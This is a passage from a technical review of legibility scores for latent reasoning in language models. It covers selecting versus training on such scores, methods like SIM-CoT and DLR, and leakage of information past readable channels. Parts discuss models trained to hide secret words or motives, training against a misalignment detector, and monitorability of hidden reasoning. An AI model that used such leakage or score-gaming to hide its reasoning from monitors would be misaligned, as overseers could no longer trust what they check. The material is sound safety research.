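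The most convincing evidence for verbalizers comes from tests where researchers plant a fact that the model conceals. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide a secret word. They verbalized the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models. In a test by Anthropic, automated auditors looked for a hidden motive trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They found it in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. So a verbalizer can reveal something true that the model's output doesn't, though not reliably. A planted secret may also be easier to detect than one step of a calculation.

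A check becomes less informative once it is part of the reward. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that adding a fact-checking reward made an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B more truthful. But the reward checks only for exact matches, so a verbalizer could satisfy it by getting names right while still inventing the reasoning around them. Anyone who plans to use a legibility score to select answers or to train the model itself, rather than its reader, should therefore hold out a separately trained reader and a set of problems with known intermediate steps and answers. The score should also be higher than that of a description another model can write from the prompt alone.

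## How does selecting by a legibility score differ from training on it?

To select by a legibility score, a developer has a finished model produce several answers and keeps the one that scores best. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so high-scoring answers are right as often as they were before. Training on the score changes the weights, which can change how well the score predicts correctness.

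### A worked example of selection

As an illustration, suppose a model answers 33% of problems correctly and produces a readable trace for 84% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. The first two figures are Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results for Coconut on GPT-2 Small, where a trace counts as readable if every step passes two of three checks. The 25% is invented, but it is consistent with the gap of up to 62 points that they report.

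Out of 1,000 answers, 330 are right and 277 of those are readable. Another 670 are wrong and about 168 of those are readable. So 277 of the 445 readable answers are right, or 62%. With $p$ for accuracy, $a$ for the readable share of right answers and $b$ for the readable share of wrong ones, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{readable}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} = \frac{0.277}{0.445} \approx 0.62$$

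Now suppose the developer draws four independent answers to each problem and picks a readable one at random, or any answer if none is readable. At least one answer is readable for 90% of problems, and the chosen answer is correct for 62% of those. For the other 10% of problems, the chosen answer is correct only about one time in ten. Overall accuracy is 57%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a system that declines to answer when it finds nothing acceptable. With $r = pa + (1-p)b$ for the share of all answers that are readable, its accuracy with $n$ samples is

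$$S_n = \frac{pa}{r}\left[1 - (1-r)^n\right]$$

For four samples, this gives an accuracy of 56%, one percentage point less than when the developer guesses. The bracketed term approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so accuracy can't exceed $pa/r$, which is again 62%.

| Samples per problem | At least one sample is right | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 55% | 46% |
| 4 | 80% | 57% |
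| 8 | 96% | 62% |

Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 32, as used in some experiments with reward probes, would add only about half a point. Real systems plateau in the same way. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when sampled often enough, produced at least one right answer for 98% of a set of competition maths problems, but choosing the most common answer got only about 43% right.

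The ceiling depends only on accuracy and the ratio of $b$ to $a$. A stricter definition of "readable" helps only if it removes a larger share of the readable wrong answers than of the readable right ones. If every step had to pass all three checks, $a$ would fall from 84% to 67%, and $b$ would have to fall below 20% for the ceiling to rise. Adding a second reader helps only under the same condition, which isn't met if both readers make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

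If the score is graded and the highest-scoring answer is selected, the ceiling on accuracy is the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, which could be more or less than 62%. If a few wrong answers get extremely high scores, drawing more samples can lower accuracy because it makes selecting one of them more likely.

The worked example is optimistic because it assumes that every problem is equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average competition problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten tries. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If the model in the worked example solves half the problems 60% of the time and the other half 6% of the time, its average accuracy is still 33%, but selecting from four samples gives 48%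 instead of 57%, and the ceiling drops to 51%.

Selection will help even less if a readable trace is mostly a sign that the problem is easy, because $a$ and $b$ will then be much closer among attempts at the same problem.

### What training can change

In the example, 44% of all answers are readable. Training that rewards readability pushes this share, $r = pa + (1-p)b$, up. The share can rise because the model gets more answers right (higher $p$), makes more of its right answers readable (higher $a$), or makes more of its wrong answers readable (higher $b$). The next table shows each change alone, then a case in which nearly all answers are readable.

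| Change | Accuracy ($p$) | Right answers readable ($a$) | Wrong answers readable ($b$) | All answers readable ($r$) | Right, if readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 84% | 25% | 44% | 62% |
| More right answers | 41% | 84% | 25% | 49% | 70% |
| More readable right answers | 33% | 98% | 25% | 49% | 66% |
| More readable wrong answers | 33% | 84% | 32% | 49% | 56% |
| Nearly everything readable | 33% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 33% |

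A developer who sees only that the readable share has risen from 44% to 49% can't tell which of the three changes caused it. Making right answers more readable is harmless and makes the score a slightly better filter. Making wrong answers more readable makes the score a worse filter, even though the rise in the readable share looks like progress. In the last row, a readable answer is no more likely to be right than any other, so the score has become useless as a filter even though training raised the readable share.

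Starting from the example's numbers, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the readable share by 0.59 points, an extra point on $a$ raises it by 0.33, and an extra point on $b$ raises it by 0.67. Point for point, making wrong answers readable therefore raises the share slightly more than getting more answers right. Which change happens depends on how easily training can produce each one, which the formula doesn't include. But getting maths problems right is hard for a small model, and adjusting its activations may well be easier.

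The developer can tell these cases apart only by checking the answers. If accuracy is still 33% and 70% of answers are readable, then at least 55% of the wrong answers must be readable, even if every right one is. This check takes many graded answers, because a sample of 200 estimates accuracy only to within 6 or 7 points, barely enough to distinguish 33% from 41%. It also requires problems with known answers, but a legibility score would be most useful on problems without them.

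### How the score reaches the weights

Methods of training on a score differ in what they can change. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $y$ for a text it writes and $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability of that text. Let $R(y,\theta)$ be a score read from the model's activations as it processes the text. The direction in which to change the weights to raise the average score, called the gradient, has two terms:

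$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R(y,\theta)\right]$$

The first term makes high-scoring texts more probable. The second changes the weights so that the same text produces different activations and gets a higher score.

Suppose a model answers the problem about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus correctly, with 70, in 20% of samples and answers 80 in the rest. The readability score is 0.9 when it answers 70 and 0.3 when it answers 80, so the average is 0.42. The first term can raise the average by making 70 more common. The second can raise it to 0.9 by changing the activations behind 80 until they also score 0.9, but 80% of the answers would still be wrong.

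Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, follow only the first term. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that they use the value of a finished text's score but not its slope, so they work even for scores that have no slope, such as whether a program passes its tests. Backpropagation through the reader adds the second term. It computes how the score would change with a small change in each activation, then adjusts the weights to produce the activation changes that raise the score. This requires a reader whose score has a slope, such as a linear probe or a vocabulary projection.

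The second term isn't harmful in itself. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms to train models that give texts numerical grades. The reward measures how close the model's grade is to a known correct grade, so it depends on the model's weights. The first term improves the reasoning that the model writes before grading, and the second corrects the grade directly. This is safe because the model can get a high reward only by giving a grade close to the correct one. A legibility score isn't tied to a correct answer in this way, so activations that score well may belong to a wrong answer.

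A developer can remove the second term by running the reader on a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model. The copy processes the text that the trained model wrote, and the reader scores the copy's activations. The trained weights then affect the score only through the text. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a reward from a fixed external model has zero gradient with respect to the trained weights.

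| Method | Makes high-scoring text more common | Can change the score of a given text |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among answers | Only in what the user sees | No |
| Policy gradient, reader on the current model | Yes | Yes, as a side effect |
| Backpropagation through the reader | Yes | Yes, directly |
| Policy gradient, reader on a frozen copy | Yes | No |

The side effect in the second row arises because every update changes activations as well as output probabilities. Policy gradient doesn't push the activations toward a higher score, but they can drift until the reader no longer fits them. Reading activations from a frozen copy avoids this drift, but the score then reflects how the copy processes the text, not how the trained model produced it.

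Frozen copies also don't help with models like Coconut, which reason in latent tokens. A copy given only the question and the answer would produce its own latent tokens, and their readability is weak evidence of how readable the trained model's are. If a developer adds noise to the latent tokens so that policy gradient can sample several versions, the activations become part of what the model samples. The first term then makes high-scoring activations more probable, so the two routes are no longer separate.

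A KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities near their starting values, mainly limits the first route. In the crossword example, the second route raised the score without changing how often the model gave each answer, so the penalty would barely have increased.

### Choosing among answers in practice

Researchers have tried selecting answers with internal signals of correctness, but not yet with a score for how readable the steps are. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) uses Huginn-3.5B, a model that passes its activations through the same block of layers 32 times before it produces text. Each attempt starts from random noise, so attempts at the same problem can differ. The researchers trained a small classifier on the activations from all 32 passes to predict whether the answer would be right. The classifier outputs only a probability and gives a person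 no steps to follow.

Their selection method draws 20 attempts and gives each a score $R$. It then picks attempts at random and accepts each with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

until it has accepted one. Here $R_{\max}$ is the best score among the 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, an attempt that scores 0.1 below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance when picked. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method turns into best-of-n, which always keeps the top score. Du and colleagues argue that best-of-n works well only with a nearly perfect classifier, because it is more likely to pick out the classifier's mistakes.

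| Test | AUROC of the classifier | Single attempt | Most common of 20 answers | Selected by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.88 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| SVAMP (simpler school maths) | 0.99 | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.67 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.81 | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |

On SVAMP the classifier has an almost perfect AUROC, yet selection adds only two points. Of the 1,000 test problems, the model got 486 right in every attempt and 454 wrong in every attempt. Only 60 had a mixture, so even a perfect selector would have reached 54.6% accuracy. Most of that AUROC must come from distinguishing problems the model gets right from problems it gets wrong, which doesn't help choose among attempts at one problem.

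Still, selection solved about 52 of the 60 mixed problems (a figure obtained by subtraction), where the choice of attempt mattered, compared with about 31 for a single attempt. Kirin, by contrast, found that a probe could hardly tell right attempts from wrong ones on the same GSM8K problem. This may be because Kirin's probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, while this classifier averages over every token, including the answer. When Du and colleagues gave the classifier only the first ten tokens, its AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

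Selection had more chances to help when the attempts varied more. With 16 passes instead of 32, the number of mixed SVAMP problems rose from 60 to 136, and selection reached 56.0% accuracy. On GSM8K it reached 43.4%, ten points above a single attempt. The method also worked on ordinary language models, using activations from successive layers instead of passes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised Qwen-3-4B's accuracy from 34.7% to 49.0%, compared with 36.8% for choosing the most common answer.

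Du and colleagues also describe the improvement as theoretically guaranteed, but the guarantee is very weak. They prove that accuracy is at most $\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\beta}$ below what a perfect classifier would give, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any score. Since accuracy can't be off by more than 1, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta/4$. At the largest $\beta$ they tested, 0.1, every right answer would have to score above 0.975 and every wrong one below 0.025, which would give the classifier an AUROC of 1.

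Selection can also help with code, which is usually checked by running tests that a developer may not have. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model can assign a higher probability to an incorrect program than to a correct one. CodeLlama 7B did this on a task that asked for the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list. The incorrect program looped over the odd positions instead.

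Their method takes pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task and records the activation at the last token of each. It subtracts one activation from the other and finds the main direction along which these differences vary. A new program's score is the position of its activation along that direction, at the layer that worked best on a validation set. Like the classifier for Huginn, the score predicts whether an answer is correct but doesn't show why.

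On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, ranking several samples by the score improved the first-attempt success rate by 21.3% on average over four models. RankEF, an existing method trained to rank code, improved it by 17.7%. On the harder BigCodeBench, the improvement was 51.1%, but picking a sample at random gave 32.5%, so only about a third of the gain comes from the score.

### Choosing among models

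A developer can also use internals to choose between finished models that perform equally well on every available test. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show this in a very simple setting in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every positive example had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every negative example met neither condition. A model could therefore learn either to count or to check nesting. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in the training data.

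The two rules disagree about strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. Li and colleagues tried to predict how each model would classify these strings, using only its attention patterns on familiar ones. They looked for attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on) that separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Knowing whether a model had these heads improved the prediction beyond what the number of layers and other training settings could provide.

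Some of these heads predicted the nesting rule but worked against it. When Li and colleagues switched them off, the models followed the rule more. The pattern reflected what the model had learned but did not carry it out. It would still have helped someone choose a model. The main caveat is that the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance, so they knew which pattern to look for.

Selecting by general readability is riskier. For example, of Aswal and colleagues' ordinary and mixed-stage versions of Coconut on Llama, the more readable one was much less accurate.

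### When selection becomes training

The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* applies the Bayes calculation to whole models. It supposes that one training idea in ten produces an aligned AI (one with the goals its developers intended), and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If a developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, the post predicts that the chance will stay near 10%. This assumes that a tiny change in weights can get a misaligned model through the test, so that $b$, the worked example's symbol for the pass rate of misaligned models, rises from 10% to nearly 100%.

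The 50% assumes that every new model is a fresh draw. The post concedes that developers rarely work this way, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next and aim for the highest score they can get. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of Coconut with different settings, keeps the one with the most readable answers, trains 20 variations on that one, and repeats this for ten rounds. This is a slow way of training on the score, even though no gradient passes through the reader. A setting that makes wrong answers readable survives each round just as well as one that makes more answers right. The search can also reward changes in the activations that leave the text the same, which policy gradient doesn't reward.

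Chance adds to the problem. If all 20 versions were actually 44% readable and the developer scored 200 answers from each, the best-scoring one would appear to be about 51% readable.

Suppose the developer also uses selection to create training data, keeping only the readable answers in the worked example and training the model to imitate them. At best, the model imitates them perfectly, so accuracy rises from 33% to 62% and every answer is readable. A second round would add nothing, because the filter would accept every answer, including the 38% that are wrong. Du and colleagues suggest going further and using their classifier's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, since selection can't help when every attempt is wrong.

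There are fair objections to drawing such a sharp line between selection and training. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so discarding failures may help less than one would expect from the 50% figure. The same difficulty arises with problems the model never solves. Another commenter argued that selection and training both change which models a developer ends up with, and that a standard training objective already overlaps with whatever the test measures. A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are better used in training and others better kept in reserve, and that the measures left out of training determine what a developer can still check. By that reasoning, a developer who has chosen settings by their readable share for ten rounds can no longer use that share as an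 independent check, and needs graded answers that played no part in those choices.

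## What happens when a model is trained to have readable latent steps?

Several groups have trained models so that a decoder can turn their latent tokens into written steps, mostly to raise accuracy. Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, came closest to directly testing what this training does. They rewarded the model for how well its decoded steps fit together, and in one experiment they gave no reward for correct answers.

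### Rewarding steps that fit together

ATP-Latent is a variant of Coconut built on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It first learns from written solutions. For each latent token, it predicts an average and a spread, then draws the token at random from that distribution, so repeated attempts at one question can differ. A second language model, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the equation that each pair of latent tokens replaced. The decoder receives only those two tokens, not the question.

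Reinforcement learning follows. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, the decoder translates their latent tokens, and a program computes the coherence of each attempt:

$$R_{\text{coh}} = \frac{\text{decoded equations whose result reappears}}{\text{all decoded equations}}$$

A result reappears if it is on the left side of a later equation or in the final answer. The table applies this rule to some invented decodings of the problem about Bailey's savings, where the right answer is 60.

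| Decoded steps | Answer | Correct? | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 8 = 40, 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 | Yes | 1 |
| 5 × 8 = 40, 100 + 40 = 140 | 140 | No | 1 |
| 5 × 8 = 45, 100 − 45 = 55 | 55 | No | 1 |
| 5 × 8 = 40, 100 − 45 = 55 | 55 | No | 0.5 |

Coherence doesn't measure whether the arithmetic is right or whether the operation suits the question. A wrong method gets a perfect score if the model carries it through consistently. For example, a model whose steps decode to 30 + 30 = 60 on every question would get one by answering 60 every time.

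Before reinforcement learning, correct attempts were more coherent on average than incorrect ones. Zheng and Lee grouped attempts at the same question, then normalized each attempt's coherence by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's spread. The normalized values averaged 0.26 for correct attempts and −0.33 for incorrect ones. Because attempts are compared only within the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain this gap, though it may explain part of the gap Dilgren and Wiegreffe found.

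If both sets of values roughly follow bell curves, the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. The link must be stronger on questions with mixed results, because groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect average zero and dilute both figures. Part of the link may exist because the last equation counts as coherent only if its result matches the answer, so coherence partly measures whether the answer agrees with the decoded steps.

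Zheng and Lee tried two rewards. The main one is

$$f = (1 + 0.1\,R_{\text{coh}})\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ and $R_{\text{format}}$ are 1 or 0. Coherence adds up to 0.1 to a correct answer and nothing to a wrong one. That sounds minor, but the training method normalizes rewards within each group. When every attempt at a question is correct and well formatted, coherence is the only remaining difference, and the normalization scales it up. This reward therefore pushes the model to make its right answers more coherent and puts no direct pressure on its wrong ones. The second reward, $R_{\text{coh}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$, drops correctness, so a coherent wrong answer earns as much as a coherent right one.

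| ATP-Latent | GSM8K | Average of four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| Rewarded for coherence and format only | 40.9% | 46.7% |
| Rewarded for correctness, coherence and format | 42.3% | 47.7% |

Rewarding coherence but not correctness didn't hurt accuracy and may have helped a little. The gain on GSM8K was about 12 of 1,319 test problems, which could be chance, although accuracy rose on all four tests. Zheng and Lee write that this reward improved GSM8K performance "in the first 800 steps". At the batch size they list, one pass through their reinforcement learning data would take at least 4,800 steps, so 800 steps is at most a sixth of a pass. The quoted phrase doesn't show whether accuracy then levelled off or fell.

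It is also hard to attribute much improvement to the coherence bonus in the main reward. Zheng and Lee describe a run without it as clearly worse on GSM8K. But when they trained a closely related model, Coconut with a step decoder added, without any coherence reward, its score rose from 40.0% to 42.1%, almost the same as ATP-Latent's rise from 40.0% to 42.3%.

The paper reports the coherence gap between right and wrong attempts only for the model before reinforcement learning. For the model after reinforcement learning, it gives examples in which both the answer and the decoded steps improved. In the coherence-only run, the gain in accuracy could raise average coherence by at most 0.9 points, so any rise beyond that must have come from right or wrong attempts becoming more coherent.

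Zheng and Lee hoped that rewarding coherence would discourage shortcuts that bypass the latent tokens. They didn't edit a decoded step to see whether the answer changed to match, but they did limit how many latent tokens the model could use. ATP-Latent solved 13.8% of GSM8K problems with one pair of latent tokens and 42.2% with up to five pairs. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 12.4% and 39.7%. So the model relied on its latent tokens about as much before the coherence reward as after it.

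### Training each latent token to spell out a step

The decoder in ATP-Latent comes from an earlier method, SIM-CoT, which uses no reward. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed SIM-CoT after finding that Coconut's training could collapse when they increased the number of latent steps. In one failed run with five steps, accuracy fell to 12.5%. The latent tokens had become nearly identical, and projecting them onto the vocabulary gave numbers but almost no operators such as + and −.

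SIM-CoT gives each latent step its own target. If $z_k$ is the latent token for step $k$ and $s_k$ is that step in the written solution, the decoder learns to write $s_k$ from $z_k$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k)$$

Training adds this loss to the usual loss on the answer. The gradient passes through the decoder into the latent tokens, so the model learns to produce tokens that the decoder can read. This is backpropagation through a reader, but the target is a correct step, which is a safeguard that a general readability score lacks because it would reward any readable step. After training, the model answers without the decoder, which can still be used to inspect the latent tokens.

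Wei and colleagues report that Coconut gained 8.2 points on GPT-2, which put it ahead of written reasoning, which scored 42.7%. They also report a gain of 3.0 points for CODI on Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and Lee later trained some of the same combinations themselves, as did Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*

| Base method and model | Wei and colleagues, without → with SIM-CoT | Later reruns, without → with SIM-CoT |
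|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 36.6% → 44.8% | – |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 33.2% → 42.2% | 35.6% → 35.9% (Zheng and Lee) |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.0% → 42.6% | 43.6% → 42.2% (Cui and colleagues) |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 52.7% → 56.1% | 55.6% → 56.0% (Cui and colleagues) |
| CODI, Llama 8B | 61.1% → 64.1% | – |

For CODI on Llama 1B, most of the reported gain comes from a low baseline. Shen and colleagues had already reached 55.6% without SIM-CoT, and Cui and colleagues matched that figure. For Coconut, the order of training seems to matter. Zheng and Lee got almost no gain when they trained with the decoder from the start, but reached 40.0% when they added it to a fully trained Coconut model.

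It is also unclear whether readability causes the improvement. Cui and colleagues raised Coconut on GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1% without a decoder, just by continuing to train it on examples from earlier stages, a gain nearly as large as SIM-CoT's best. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, a similar mixing of stages raised accuracy on Llama while making the latent tokens much less readable. When Wei and colleagues replaced the 1B decoder with a 3B or 8B one, accuracy on Llama 1B dropped to about 50%, below the 52.7% it reached with no decoder. They suggest that a decoder of a different size represents things differently from the model, which may well be right. If so, the benefit depends on a good match between the two networks, not just on giving the latent tokens readable targets.

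Wei and colleagues did not compare how often right and wrong answers have readable steps, and their decoded examples all end in correct answers. A decoder trained only to write equations will probably write one for a wrong answer too, so a readable step is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Whether the step fits the question and the answer matters more.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how informative the decoder's text is about a property other than correctness. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark about what the answer might be, and trained classifiers to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. On GSM8k, the classifiers' average AUROC was about 0.81 when they read only SIM-CoT's answer. The decoder's text raised this to about 0.83, while plain vocabulary projection of the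 same latent tokens raised it to about 0.89. Projection did equally well on CODI, which had no step decoder in training.

On everyday-knowledge questions, the decoder produced the same fragment, beginning with "People", for every latent token. SIM-CoT still answered 64.4% of these questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for CODI. Earlier studies found that models can answer such questions without their latent tokens, so there may have been no steps to decode. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that the decoded text was uninformative.

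Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence about whether a model uses its latent steps to produce its answer. After the latent steps, they took the latent token, added random noise about a hundred times its size, and let the model answer.

| Model on Llama 1B | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% |
| SIM-CoT (added to CODI) | 56.0% | 10.1% |
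| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.03% |

SIM-CoT was about as accurate as CODI but depended much more on its latent tokens. That dependence is useful for monitoring a model, but it didn't appear everywhere. On GPT-2, noise in the latent tokens reduced both methods to similar accuracy, 8.9% for CODI and 7.1% for SIM-CoT. On ProsQA's logic puzzles, SIM-CoT on Llama still scored 97.6% with noise. Like the earlier removal tests, the noise tests can't show whether the model uses the equation the decoder writes or something else in the same vector.

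### Rewarding steps that lead another model to the answer

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the vectors with a fixed set of symbols. Its method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), turns written solutions into images, compresses the images with a text-recognition network, and sorts the results into 10,000 types. Each type becomes a new word in the model's vocabulary. The model learns to write roughly six of these words before its answer, and a decoder translates them into ordinary text.

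DLR then uses reinforcement learning with a process alignment reward. The decoder translates the latent words, and a frozen copy of the original model reads the question together with the translation and gives its own answer. The latent words earn the reward if that answer is correct. The total reward is

$$r = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{process}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Unlike coherence, this reward depends on correctness, so a consistent but mistaken chain shouldn't earn it. The decoder and the set of symbols stay frozen during this stage, so the model can raise the reward mainly by choosing different latent words, not by changing what each word decodes to. The weakness is that the frozen copy also reads the question, so if it can solve the problem unaided, a useless translation earns the same reward as a good one.

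Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on school maths was 48.0% before reinforcement learning, 59.6% after training without the process reward, and 63.3% with it. The process reward accounts for 3.7 of the 15.3 points gained. It added 2.1 points on problems with larger numbers and almost nothing on two easier tests. The model still scores far below the 81.2% it reaches with written reasoning, but it uses about 6 latent words instead of 127 tokens.

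Chang and colleagues don't report how often the translations of right and wrong answers make sense. In one of their examples, the model's answer is right but the translation doesn't lead to it. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to keep, and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. Asked how many years pass before the tree makes money, the model correctly answered 1. The translation multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. Chang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise in the translation and maintain that the latent words reliably carry the calculation. That could be true, but this translation isn't evidence for it, and a frozen copy that ignored the translation could have answered 1 from the question alone.

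The closest thing to a causal test in the DLR paper was stopping the model after four latent words, which lowered average accuracy over four tests by 12.4 points. The answers therefore depend on the latent words, as with ATP-Latent, but this result doesn't show whether they depend on the content of the translation. DLR would be unusually easy to test further, because a researcher can swap one latent word for another as easily as editing text.

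### Two older attempts at built-in legibility

Researchers trained networks to be more readable before latent reasoning existed. In two cases, they found that information had moved to places the reader wasn't examining.

The first case concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) by changing the function that each MLP applies to its neurons. If $x$ is the list of neuron inputs, the new function is

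$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Large inputs keep most of their value and small ones shrink. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 become roughly 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. This makes the network more likely to give a concept its own neuron instead of spreading it over many. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a plausible meaning rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

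The change hurt performance until the researchers added a step that rescales the layer's output. Rescaling can also make small values large again, so the network could still use concepts spread thinly over many neurons. A person who judges a neuron by the texts that activate it most strongly would miss these concepts. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the method may make some features easier to read by making others harder to find.

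Anthropic's researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, which are used to interpret a finished network without changing how it trains. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues explained in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that they no longer expected changes to the architecture to be enough. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI have since gone back to changing how the model is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models with nearly all weights fixed at zero. The circuits they found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. They also checked that these circuits could do the tasks with the rest of the network switched off, the kind of causal test that the latent reasoning papers lack. However, these sparse models are much less capable than ordinary models of the same size.

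*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept bottleneck model, which first scores concepts that people have chosen and then predicts a label from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "black wings" and "hooked beak" before naming the species. The design seems to guarantee that the readable concepts determine the answer, and a person can correct a concept's score and see the label change.

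The scores, however, are numbers between 0 and 1 and can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.98 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this leakage occurs and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove it. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) used strict yes-or-no concepts, modelled how concepts depend on each other, and added a separate channel for information that the concepts don't cover. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the extra channel isn't readable.

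Latent tokens have far more room for leakage than a concept score. In Llama 1B, a latent token is a list of 2,048 numbers, and SIM-CoT requires only that a decoder can recover one short equation from it. The answer loss also trains these numbers, so they can encode anything else that helps produce the answer. DLR's symbols hold much less information. But a choice among 10,000 symbols still carries about 13 bits, so six symbols carry about 80, while any whole number below 1,000 needs only 10. If several symbols decode to nearly the same text, the choice between them could encode the answer without the decoded text showing it.

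### The missing comparison

None of the three latent reasoning papers compares how often right and wrong answers have readable steps, on the same problems before and after training. That comparison would settle whether this kind of training preserves the link between readability and correctness. Zheng and Lee report only the share for right answers, so their model may reason better, or its mistakes may just look coherent.

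The comparison would take little compute. At ATP-Latent's accuracy, one pass over GSM8K's test problems yields about 760 wrong answers, enough to detect a rise of roughly 5 points in the share with readable latent steps. A researcher would need to score readability with both the training decoder and a held-out reader, such as vocabulary projection, to see whether the model had merely adapted to the decoder. Repeating the measurement during training would also be useful. Jin and colleagues had to test Coconut throughout training to find that its response to edited problems weakened when its reasoning became fully latent.

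Detecting leakage requires a different test, which DLR's tools would allow. A researcher could translate the model's latent words into text, convert that text back into latent words with the original image pipeline, and let the model answer from those. If accuracy stayed about the same, the readable text would contain the information needed to answer. If accuracy fell sharply, either the translation would be poor or the latent words would carry something that the text leaves out. Running the same test on written solutions known to be correct would help distinguish these explanations by showing how much the conversion itself reduces accuracy.

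## What happens when an internal correctness signal becomes the reward?

Researchers know more about how training affects two other internal correctness signals, a model's confidence and a probe's score. Neither gives a person any steps to follow, so the results apply to legibility only by analogy. They are still the best-measured comparison available, because the experimenters checked the model's answers against an outside standard as the reward rose.

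### Using confidence as a reward

A language model is confident about its next word if a few candidates get nearly all of the probability. Two common measures of this are entropy $H$, which is low for a confident model, and self-certainty $C$, which is high:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v), \qquad C(p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. An answer's score is the average over its tokens. An invented vocabulary of four words shows how the measures differ.

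| Probabilities of the four words | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 2.08 |
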